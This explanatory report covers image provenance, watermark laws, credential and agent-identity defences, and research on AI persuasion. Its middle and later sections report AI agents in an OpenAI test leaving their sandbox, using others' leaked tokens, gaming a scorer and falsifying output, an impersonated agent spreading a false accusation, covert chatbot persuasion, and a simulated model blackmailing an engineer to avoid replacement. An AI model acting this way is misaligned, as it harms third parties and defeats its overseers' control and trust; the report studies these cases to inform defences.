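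| Yes, but it doesn't mention AI | Yes | The two contradict each other | 2,000 |

The joint check correctly classified all 3,500 images, which were versions of the same 500 AI-generated pictures. Of the 2,000 contradictory files, 500 contained the watermarked picture unchanged. In the other 1,500, the picture had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

The watermark consisted of 256 bits, and the detector counted a picture as marked if it recovered more than 192 of them (75%). A picture without a watermark should match about 128 by chance. If each bit were a fair coin toss, the standard deviation would be 8, so a false detection would require a result more than eight standard deviations above average. The lowest result for any marked picture was about 231 bits, after cropping, which is far enough above 128 that perfect accuracy is not surprising.

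It would be harder to achieve outside the laboratory. Nemecek and colleagues used a single, unusually robust watermark and already had the right detector for it. A real verifier would need access to the detectors of many AI companies, and some companies keep theirs private to make attacks harder. The experiment also included no signed photographs from real cameras, which belong in the third row. The detector raised no false alarms on unmarked pictures, which suggests that it would seldom raise one on camera photographs, but nobody tested this.

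The third row is also the outcome a determined attacker would want. If the attacker removes the watermark before signing, the contradiction disappears and only the misleading manifest remains. Nemecek and colleagues call this arguably more dangerous than the contradiction, and they cite a mathematical proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks. An attacker can also add an AI watermark to a real, signed photograph, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove the picture is fake.

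The joint check might have detected Horshack's AI-generated pug image, because Google's Gemini generated it and Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID into its models' images. Whether the watermark survived Horshack's enlargement and conversion of the image is unknown.

### What a social platform does to the evidence

A reader is more likely to see Lena's bridge on social media than in the file that the camera saved. Platforms often compress uploaded pictures and discard the attached data. What remains of the evidence depends on exactly what the platform does. This table applies the rules from the Microsoft study, assuming that Lena's newspaper has also added a watermark and stored the manifest:

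| What the platform does | Attached manifest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the file alone | Valid | High confidence |
| Removes only the manifest | Missing | High confidence, because the watermark leads to the stored copy and the hash still matches |
| Removes the manifest and compresses the picture | Missing | Low confidence, because the watermark leads to the stored copy but the hash no longer matches |
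| Compresses the picture and adds its own signed record of the change | Valid | High confidence in the platform's version, if the verifier trusts the platform |

The third case is a serious gap because compression is so common on the web. An investigator can still use the watermark to find the original and compare the two, but a program can't tell from the failed hash whether the platform compressed the picture or someone altered the bridge. The fourth case resembles DKIM2, in which each forwarder of an email signs for its own changes.

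Young and colleagues ask platforms to keep the manifests they receive, let users download them in full and consider adding new ones when they alter a file. They found that platforms display provenance in "vastly different" ways, which makes it hard for users to learn what a label means.

Many AI-generated pictures reach the platforms without a watermark or provenance label to preserve. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey of AI image generators in which only 38% had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels.

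### Marking duties in Europe and California

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. It also requires people and companies that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial.

In July the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This gave providers of systems already on the market four more months to add the machine-readable marks, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The extension did not cover the other transparency duties, such as the one on deepfakes, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The extension ended on 2 December, so older systems now have to comply as well. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,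 whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents the code as voluntary. The code describes ways to comply with duties that are mandatory.

California's AI Transparency Act covers more of a picture's journey. Young and colleagues set out its timetable as it stood in January 2026, when the legislature was still amending it:

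| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Offer a visible label, add a hidden one and give the public a tool to detect their content |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, keep it where feasible and let users inspect it |
| January 2027 | Platforms that host generative AI systems | Not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required labels |
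| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders | Offer users the option of recording provenance |

The platforms' duty would directly address the loss of manifests, and no other law that Young and colleagues describe requires as much of platforms that receive signed media. But Young and colleagues consider the Act's requirement that labels be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" technically impossible, although the Act makes an exception for what isn't feasible. They also see a problem with its definition of provenance data, which may be broad enough to include Exif. A platform might then display an unsigned date as if it were reliable, and someone could change that date to pass off an old picture of a flood as today's.

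Both laws rely on companies obeying them. A fraudster can use an openly available model with the marking removed, and so could an AI acting on its own. The marks will help people recognise the output of ordinary commercial services, but a picture without one could still come from an AI.

### What an honest publisher gains

Defenders of C2PA can accept most of these objections, because the system's best use is to let honest publishers prove which pictures are theirs, and that doesn't depend on catching fakes. If someone alters Lena's photograph and spreads the new version, the newspaper can publish the signed original on its own website, where no platform will compress it. Anyone can check that the original has not changed since the camera signed it. The newspaper can do the same if the mayor claims an AI generated the picture.

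This is a good answer, and the Nikon case doesn't refute it. heise online argues that a picture of the US president has some credibility if a well-known agency photographer publishes it, and more if its data is cryptographically secure. The same picture has very little credibility if it comes from an unknown person who photographed a monitor far from Washington. The signature adds to an existing reputation. Unlike an anonymous account, an agency photographer who used Horshack's trick would risk their career.

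heise online goes too far when it says that photographing a screen is not enough to defeat the system. The camera's signature on such a picture is perfectly valid, and only a viewer who knows the context has reason to doubt it. Sony has tried to close this gap. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026), its cameras can record whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a display. The service covers still photographs but not video.

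Other manufacturers have continued developing image authentication despite Nikon's trouble. Canon (2026) announced in May that it was introducing a system for news organisations, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The system issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps, checks a picture's history and supports two professional cameras. On 2 December Sony extended its service from newsrooms to individual photographers, who can now share the results of a check as a web page (Pageau, 2026, *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*).

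Publishers may also have to protect their archives, because C2PA allows signatures based on P-256, the curve now under suspicion. Nemecek and colleagues used P-256 for their test files. A newspaper could add a timestamp or a second, stronger signature, but only before forgery becomes practical.

Signing may help honest publishers but harm people who can't safely or easily sign their pictures. Young and colleagues expect that as signed pictures become common, viewers may grow suspicious of unsigned ones. Someone who films soldiers attacking civilians may have only an old phone that can't sign files, or may have good reason not to attach a name to the film. A government could then try to discredit the film without forging anything, by pointing out that it has no signature. Young and colleagues suggest that verification tools may eventually have to report when they can't establish where a file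 came from, and that people will then need other evidence to judge it.

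## The OpenAI agents of July 2026: AI systems using other people's credentials

Nobody has shown that an AI acted on its own in any of the incidents described above, but in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents did so during a security test at OpenAI. They reached the internet without permission, found credentials that real users had left exposed, and used them to get into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's servers accepted the credentials because they were valid.

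### From a test to a break-in

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it can act as well as write. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran them in an environment that should have kept them off the internet, and turned off some of its usual safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

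OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report of August 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | In earlier training runs, agents use several Hugging Face users' exposed credentials |
| 8 July | Agents under test reach the public internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them with other agents |
| 11–13 July | Agents use exposed credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to get deep into its systems |
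| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

The 14 credentials were access tokens, which are long strings of characters that a website gives users so that their programs can log in. The program sends the token with each request, and the site looks up which account it belongs to. People sometimes publish a token by accident, for example by leaving it in a file they share. These 14 tokens let the holder both read and change things on the platform.

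*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Redwood Research and METR, two AI safety organisations, found about the week from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They posted about 70,000 messages, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

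Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. But failing did little to hinder the agents, and they went from running their first commands on one server to having administrator access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private collections of code. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, found the behaviour fairly cautious because the agents ran destructive commands on the cloud systems only as simulations.

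In addition to using Hugging Face, the agents used outside wikis as message boards. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki use in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions to the test. According to Greenblatt, the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, which was the most common reason they gave for joining the attack. Within four hours, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to fail them for cheating. Greenblatt's account better explains why agents that already had a way to get the answers carried on, though some were also looking for particular solutions.

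Impossible tasks probably contributed. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's designers suspected that some had no solution. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

The agents were trying to pass a test, not to manipulate people's correspondence, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. In one of the worst examples, an agent proposed a malicious change to a program and described it misleadingly. However, OpenAI says that agents also got into the platform Hugging Face's staff use for internal messages. An AI that wanted to manipulate those staff would have been well placed to start.

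### What a valid token shows

When Hugging Face's servers receive a token, they can check whether it is genuine, whether it has been revoked and what it allows. They can't tell whether it came from the owner or from an AI that found it, because both send the same characters. These agents only had to find a file containing a token, whereas the phishers who took over Signal accounts had to deceive each victim.

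The agents also left traces under other people's names. On 26 May one of them used a token to write a file to a collection associated with a user's account. Anyone who looked at the collection's history would presumably have concluded that the user had added the file. With the same access, an AI could replace a research team's data or leave the team a fake note from a colleague. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The company replaced the affected credentials and advised all users to replace theirs.

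The tokens also didn't help to identify the attacker. Hugging Face could tell from the pattern of activity that it was dealing with AI agents, but on 16 July it still didn't know which model they were using. The connection emerged when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The agents' own records were also not fully reliable, because the outside investigators found deliberately falsified output in more than 7% of the transcripts they examined.

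### An agent that took a stranger for its owner

An AI agent can also be deceived by a false identity. In *Agents of Chaos*, published in February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe an experiment with six agents that had their own email accounts and accounts on Discord, a chat service. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them misbehave.

One of the agents, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. When someone else asked Ash for private information about other people, Ash refused and referred the person to Chris. The person then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again. Ash still refused, because the account's permanent ID number was not Chris's. But when the impostor opened a new private chat, Ash could not see the earlier conversation and accepted the display name as proof of identity. On the impostor's instructions,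 Ash deleted its own memory and configuration files, changed its name and gave the impostor administrator access.

After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same trick to spread a false accusation. The researcher, posing as "Chris", told Ash that someone called Haman Harasha (the name of a biblical villain) was trying to harm Chris and all Jews, and asked Ash to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed the warning to its entire contact list. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but couldn't because of an unrelated suspension. Within minutes, several recipients were asking the researcher about the message.

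This was covert manipulation, though only as an experiment. The recipients got a false accusation from an account they knew, and the person behind it stayed hidden. Checking the email's signature would not have helped them, because the email did come from Ash's account.

In another experiment, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added invented holidays with special rules. On one of them, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash emailed another agent to try to make it shut down. Ash would have noticed the edits if it had saved the document's hash along with the link and checked the document against that hash before each use. If Ash's software had accepted only rules that Chris had signed, the document would have had no authority.

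Shapira and colleagues present these as case studies and give no success rates. Several researchers tried to pass as an owner and failed before one succeeded. An agent also refused to help forge the sender of an email, and more than 14 versions of fake system commands failed in another test. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since surpassed, so an agent set up today might be harder to fool.

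It would be safer not to leave the decision to the model. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent Discord ID into the agent's instructions, but admit that this works only on Discord. A more general solution is for owners to sign their instructions with a private key, and for a small program outside the model to check the signature. A stranger then couldn't give orders as Chris, however convincing they were. Signing doesn't prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent has to read for its work.

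### Keys that stay in a chip and tokens that expire

The tokens that the agents found in July had two weaknesses. Anyone could copy them, and they still worked.

A key held in hardware removes the first weakness. A chip in a phone, computer or USB stick creates a private key and never releases it. When the owner logs in, the website sends a new random number, the chip signs it together with the site's name, and the site checks the signature. Someone who records the signature can't reuse it, because the site sends a different number each time. If Hugging Face had accepted only this kind of login, the public dataset could not have contained 14 working credentials.

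But many programs run at night or on distant servers, with nobody there to plug in a USB stick, so websites introduced access tokens for them. Even when someone logs in with a chip, the site usually gives their browser a temporary token so that they don't have to log in again for every page, and an AI could steal that token instead.

Short-lived credentials address the second weakness. If a token expires after an hour, it will usually be useless by the time anyone finds it in a published file. A token that lasted a day could have worked throughout the July intrusion, because the agents needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator access. Short lifetimes help less when an intruder controls a server, since the intruder can often wait for the next credential. Some of the credentials the agents took from Hugging Face's servers were already temporary.

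This table compares how the defences would work against two kinds of AI intruder. It follows from how the methods work, not from any test on Hugging Face:

| Type of credential | The AI finds it in an old public file | The AI controls the owner's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access token | It works until someone revokes it | It works |
| Token that expires after an hour | It has almost certainly expired | It works, and the AI may be able to collect the next one |
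| Key in a chip | There is nothing to copy | The AI can ask the chip to sign |
| Key in a chip that requires a touch | There is nothing to copy | The AI has to get the owner to touch it |

Even with the last type, the touch shows only that somebody was there. If the AI also controls the screen, the owner may think they are approving something else.

### Requests that agents sign

An agent could also identify itself. Its operator would publish a public key, and the operator's software would sign each request the agent sends to a website, including the address and the time, so that the website could tell which company's agent sent it. If the requests that reached Hugging Face on 11 July had carried OpenAI's signature, Hugging Face would have known which company to contact immediately, instead of on 20 July.

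Few agents sign their requests cryptographically. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent systems in use, in which only ChatGPT Agent did so. That count is at least a year old and may be higher now.

Signing would work best for agents that behave well. The agents in July had left the environment OpenAI built for them, and a signing program at that environment's official exit might never have received their requests. A website can't treat every unsigned request as hostile, since ordinary browsers don't sign theirs, but it could refuse an agent's token without the operator's signature. An outsider then couldn't use a stolen token, though an AI running on the operator's own systems still could.

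### Signed records of who delegated what

A signed request identifies the agent's operator but not the person who asked for the task, and agents often pass work on to other agents. Dalugoda's protocol, Human Delegation Provenance (HDP), records each step. Suppose Lena asks an AI assistant to arrange a trip to a conference, and the assistant leaves the hotel booking to a second agent:

1. Lena's software writes a record with Lena's identity, the task, any limits on which tools the agents may use, the current session and an expiry time, and signs it.
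2. When the assistant passes on the booking, it adds an entry that describes the handover. The signature on this entry covers the original record and all earlier entries.
3. The second agent's software checks that the record has not expired and belongs to the current session, that no entry is missing, that the chain is no longer than Lena allowed, and that every signature verifies.

The last step works offline and needs only a public key, the session number and the time. If someone uses a copy of the record in another session, the check fails. Records last 24 hours by default, but Dalugoda recommends a lifetime of minutes where security matters more.

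Suppose the hotel's web page contains hidden text instructing the second agent to email all of Lena's contacts. If the agent obeys without adding an entry, an auditor can later see that nobody authorised the emails. But the text might instead lead the agent to add a genuine entry with a harmless description, such as "confirming the booking". Every signature would verify, and Dalugoda acknowledges that the protocol can't detect this. HDP also doesn't enforce Lena's limits, so another program has to compare the agents' actions with what she allowed and stop them if necessary.

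A more basic problem is that all the signatures in a first-version record use the same key, which belongs to whoever issued the record, so an entry doesn't prove which agent wrote it. Separate keys for each agent are planned for the next version. Unless a separate service does the signing, an agent that can add entries could also write itself a new record with wider permissions in Lena's name. The signatures also rely on Curve25519, one of the suspect elliptic curves. Dalugoda works for Helixar, the company behind the protocol, and describes the protocol's design but doesn't report any trial in real use.

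*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) proposes recording more about the agent itself. It combines a key pair with a fingerprint of the underlying model, a profile of its normal behaviour and a time-limited delegation from a responsible human. The fingerprint and profile address a weakness of keys. Agents are easy to copy, and any copy that has the key can produce valid signatures. So can a different model secretly put in the agent's place. A change in behaviour might reveal the replacement.

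But Ramil and colleagues explicitly leave out the theft of employees' credentials, which they regard as a separate problem. Much of the July attack depended on credentials that the agents took from Hugging Face's systems. An agent using a human's credential has no reason to present its own identity, however well designed that identity is, unless the service requires it.

### Proofs that the checking software works

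All these defences need software that checks signatures correctly. In June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, a service also gave OpenAI's agents administrator access because it checked a signed token incorrectly.

Formal verification can rule out some faults of this kind. Someone states exactly what a program must always or never do, then proves mathematically that this holds for every input the statement covers, whereas ordinary testing runs the program on only a sample of inputs. Another program then checks each step of the proof. Formal verification has long taken too much work for most software. The proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

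AI models that write proofs could make the work much cheaper. Many programs share the same libraries of ready-made code, so verifying one library can protect many programs.

Each proof covers only the property someone chose to state. For example, a program proven not to crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size might still do so on a larger input.

A proof that a program has no memory errors would not rule out mistakes in logic. A program that accepted every signature, genuine or forged, could still pass such a proof. To rule out that fault, someone would have to state and prove that the program accepts a token only if its signature matches the right key. Even that proof would not have kept the agents out of the 14 users' accounts, because a login program with no faults would still have accepted their tokens.

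## AI that manipulates through a genuine channel

The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed other people's credentials. An AI doesn't need them to manipulate people who choose to chat with it or who use it to draft their emails or shorten their news. Every signature can be valid in these cases, because the AI is either a legitimate party to the conversation or works on the text before the sender signs it or after the recipient's software checks the signature.

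In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Anyone who checked the connection would have confirmed that they were talking to Grok. Users noticed the insertions because they were clumsy, but a company, or an AI with its own aims, could be more subtle.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler attempt. They built a chatbot platform that ran on two commercial models, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks, and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week:

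- In the stealth group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening.
- The control group used the same chatbot without these instructions.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end each participant had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

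They chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits easily into conversations about jobs or money. These are the shifts in the direction the chatbot argued for:

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three questions, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| The same, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
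| Support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert argument may have had no effect on the question about $1,500 a month, since the interval for its effect includes zero. The average across the three questions was slightly clearer, with borderline statistical significance.

The effect was small partly because many people in the stealth group never encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the group had had a conversation that mentioned UBI. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60%. When the chatbot did bring up UBI, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

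Rarity doesn't fully explain the gap, though. Velez and colleagues estimate that participants who did receive the argument moved by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

The stealth group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher than the control group did on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them, and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would risk losing customers. But these differences show up only in averages over hundreds of people, and the stealth group trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did and used it about as often, so the manipulation, though not very effective, was fairly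 well hidden.

### Against debaters and fundraisers

A single open conversation can have a large effect, even compared with what experts achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat on a neutral topic.

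| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

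The AI lost its lead only when the researchers slowed it down. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second. It did no better than the coached debaters when it was restricted to their pace of about 55 words every 92 seconds. The restriction also reduced its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people hardly noticed them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

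In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity.

Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. The average shift in opinion produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human canvassers had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

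Hackenburg and colleagues point out that authentication still controls access to the places where people talk, so an AI may not reach everyone it is trying to persuade. Checks on callers and email senders can block some persuasive strangers, but they don't block a chatbot that someone already uses every day.

### Longer or better-aimed influence

The eight-week experiment found no sign that covert influence builds up. The researchers asked one UBI question every week, and the difference between the groups stayed close to zero. But even the third of the stealth group whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings averaged only about two conversations with UBI arguments over the eight weeks. The result is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that argues daily for years.

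The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect minutes afterwards, but measured the covert effect up to eight weeks after a participant had last encountered the argument. Among the 24% of respondents who had an opening for UBI within a day of the final survey, the effect of being in the stealth group was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the overall figure. When the researchers widened the period to a week, the effect dropped to 0.059. They warn against reading these figures as causal, since the participants' own behaviour determined who was counted. The figures are still consistent with an influence that fades within days. If it does, a manipulator who can choose the moment, such as the evening before a vote, would have more effect than the average suggests.

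Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Velez and colleagues paid people to use the chatbot and picked a topic on which opinions change easily, and they expect the effect would be even smaller in a prominent election. Other features made persuasion harder. The chatbot raised UBI at most once in a relevant conversation, nobody had specially trained it to persuade, and the participants knew they were in a study.

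The results are more reassuring about elections than about workplace decisions. To shift public opinion, a chatbot has to wait for people to mention politics, which they seldom do. An assistant that steers a manager toward a particular supplier may only have to wait until the manager asks which one is best, and it has to succeed only once, with one person. Nobody has run a comparable field experiment on that kind of influence.

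### Suggestions that appear while people write

A writing assistant doesn't have to wait for a relevant subject to come up either, because the user has already chosen one. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 2,582 people to write short essays. Some saw autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had slanted towards one side, and could accept them by pressing the tab key.

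The first experiment, with 1,485 people, was about standardised tests in education. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the suggestions favoured the tests and moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The open conversation about UBI had an effect of about the same size, though the topics and questions differ. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. They shifted less among people who only read a list of the same arguments before writing.

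In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for convicted felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their opinions again moved towards the AI's side, compared with those they had reported weeks earlier. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the assistant had influenced them. Telling people about the slant, either beforehand or immediately afterwards, didn't reduce the shift.

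*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had already found a similar shift among 1,506 people who wrote about social media. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with an AI spend less time retrieving ideas from memory and more time evaluating and developing the ideas it presents. However, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects and told participants what to write about. Few everyday emails concern the death penalty, so rarity may limit the real effect, as it did for the chatbot.

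An assistant can also change how others see the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political questions, then received an AI's version that they could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. Other people rated both versions without knowing which was which. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident.

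The writers generally did not want an AI to make them look more extreme. But when the researchers warned a new group that the AI tends to do this, the group edited its text no more often and preferred it about as much. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly help either.

None of these models was trying to deceive anyone, and the writers approved every word. Suppose Lena's assistant turns her mild objection to a colleague's plan into a firm one, and Lena glances at it and presses send. The signature is valid, but the colleague thinks Lena objects more strongly than she does.

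### False headlines under the BBC's logo

AI can also change a message after it arrives. In December 2024, some iPhone users saw an alert with the BBC's logo saying that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. This was false, and the BBC had not reported it. Apple's software had introduced the error while combining and shortening news notifications.

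Other false alerts under the BBC's name said that Luke Littler had won a darts final, which had not yet been played, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025). Apple's AI feature also garbled headlines from Sky News, the New York Times and the Washington Post.

This was an error, and nobody has suggested that Apple or its model intended to mislead readers. But a cryptographic check would not have caught it. Even if the BBC had signed every headline and the phone had verified each signature, the phone would still have written the false summary afterwards. An AI trying to mislead readers would be well placed to do so from the same position, because its false text would appear under a name they trust.

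The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the broadcaster complained in December and got no response until January, when Apple promised to make the AI's role clearer. After critics said this was not enough, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics.

The news summaries returned later in 2025 with iOS 26, and users choose whether to turn them on. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes the warning, shown in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." The phone also displays summarised news differently from other notifications. The warning is accurate, but readers have to do the checking themselves. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* soon reported odd summaries in the test version.

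Some of the remaining errors follow a pattern. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's summarising model on 900 ambiguous social situations. In 15% of them, the summary added an association that was not in the text, and 72% of these additions followed a stereotype. Millions of people could therefore receive summaries with the same slant, even if nobody planned it.

### An AI that works against its own company

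A more deliberate danger is an AI with goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, consider such a system at work inside the company that built it. They define a manipulation attack as an attempt to sway employees' decisions in ways that benefit the AI but harm the employees or the company. Their three categories are in the first two columns below. The third column adds what a signature could do about each:

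| Category | Methods | What a signature could do |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Promises of reward, threats | Prove later what the AI offered or threatened |
| Persuasion | Sound-looking arguments, appeals to emotion or bias | The same, but a record of good arguments may not look suspicious |
| Deception | False claims, selective omission | Expose a false claim about what another person wrote or approved |

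If the AI tells an engineer that a director has approved wider access, the engineer can ask to see the director's signed approval. This check helps, but it covers only a small part of the table. It doesn't stop the AI from leaving out a test result that would have changed the engineer's mind.

Dassanayake and colleagues argue that misaligned systems would probably attempt such attacks, that the attacks would probably succeed within a few years unless companies prepare for them, and that the results could be catastrophic. The second claim looks stronger now than it did in 2025, when they judged AI to be about as persuasive as humans in some settings. The evidence for the first claim comes mostly from simulations, such as one in which a Claude model tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs to avoid being replaced. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident did act against the company's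 wishes, but they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

### Whether a trusted AI could screen messages

Another AI might be able to detect manipulation that signatures can't. In 2021 Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, debated this online with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano imagined a future in which automated systems process most messages before the recipient reads them and describe the effect the sender seems to intend.

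Christiano's main argument was that attack and defence need similar skill. An attacker's AI chooses a message because it predicts the message will lead the reader to a decision for reasons the reader wouldn't endorse. An equally capable AI on the reader's side can make the same prediction and warn the reader.

Dai asked about a patient attacker, whose AI imitates an ordinary conversation about moral questions for as long as it takes to convert Christiano to some ideology. The AI's arguments might contain philosophical errors that neither Christiano nor a filter could detect. Dai could imagine a filter that predicts what the real Dai would naturally say and treats anything else as a sign of an attack. But then an honest change of mind would look suspicious too. Dai's own AI might advise against mentioning such a change, and humanity's moral progress would depend on what the filters predicted.

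Christiano preferred judging messages by their effect to guessing whether the sender was compromised. Suppose the attacker's AI drafts several natural replies each time and sends the one most likely to move the reader toward the conclusion it wants. A sincere person might have written any of them, but over time the errors in the replies it sends all favor that conclusion, and a filter can detect this pattern.

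To use invented numbers, suppose sincere replies move Christiano's opinion by zero points on average, with a standard deviation of one point. If the attacker always sends the most favourable of five such replies, each one moves it by about 1.16 points on average. After 20 replies the attacker has gained about 23 points, though no single reply stands out. Chance alone would usually produce a drift of no more than nine points in either direction.

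Christiano's approach assumes that the push from sincere replies averages zero, but a friend with a good argument also pushes in one direction. Christiano recognised that the filter can't see the drafts the attacker rejected, so it may be unable to tell a rigged conversation from a sound argument. Christiano thought this could happen only when the right answer depends on things that other people know but the reader and the filter don't. That is true of many questions in politics and ethics, where Dai's objection is hard to answer. The approach looks more promising for a request to change payment details, where the filter can check the facts.

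Filtering was only a minor part of Christiano's defence. He also expected people to ignore strangers, and senders to put down deposits or accept legal liability for harm. Provenance matters for these measures because a sender who can take a new identity for every message has no reputation to lose. Provenance would also help the filter. In the invented example, the pattern emerges only after many replies, so an attacker could hide it by spreading the replies over 20 accounts that seem unrelated. A signature can tie replies to one key, but somebody still has to limit how many keys one attacker can get.

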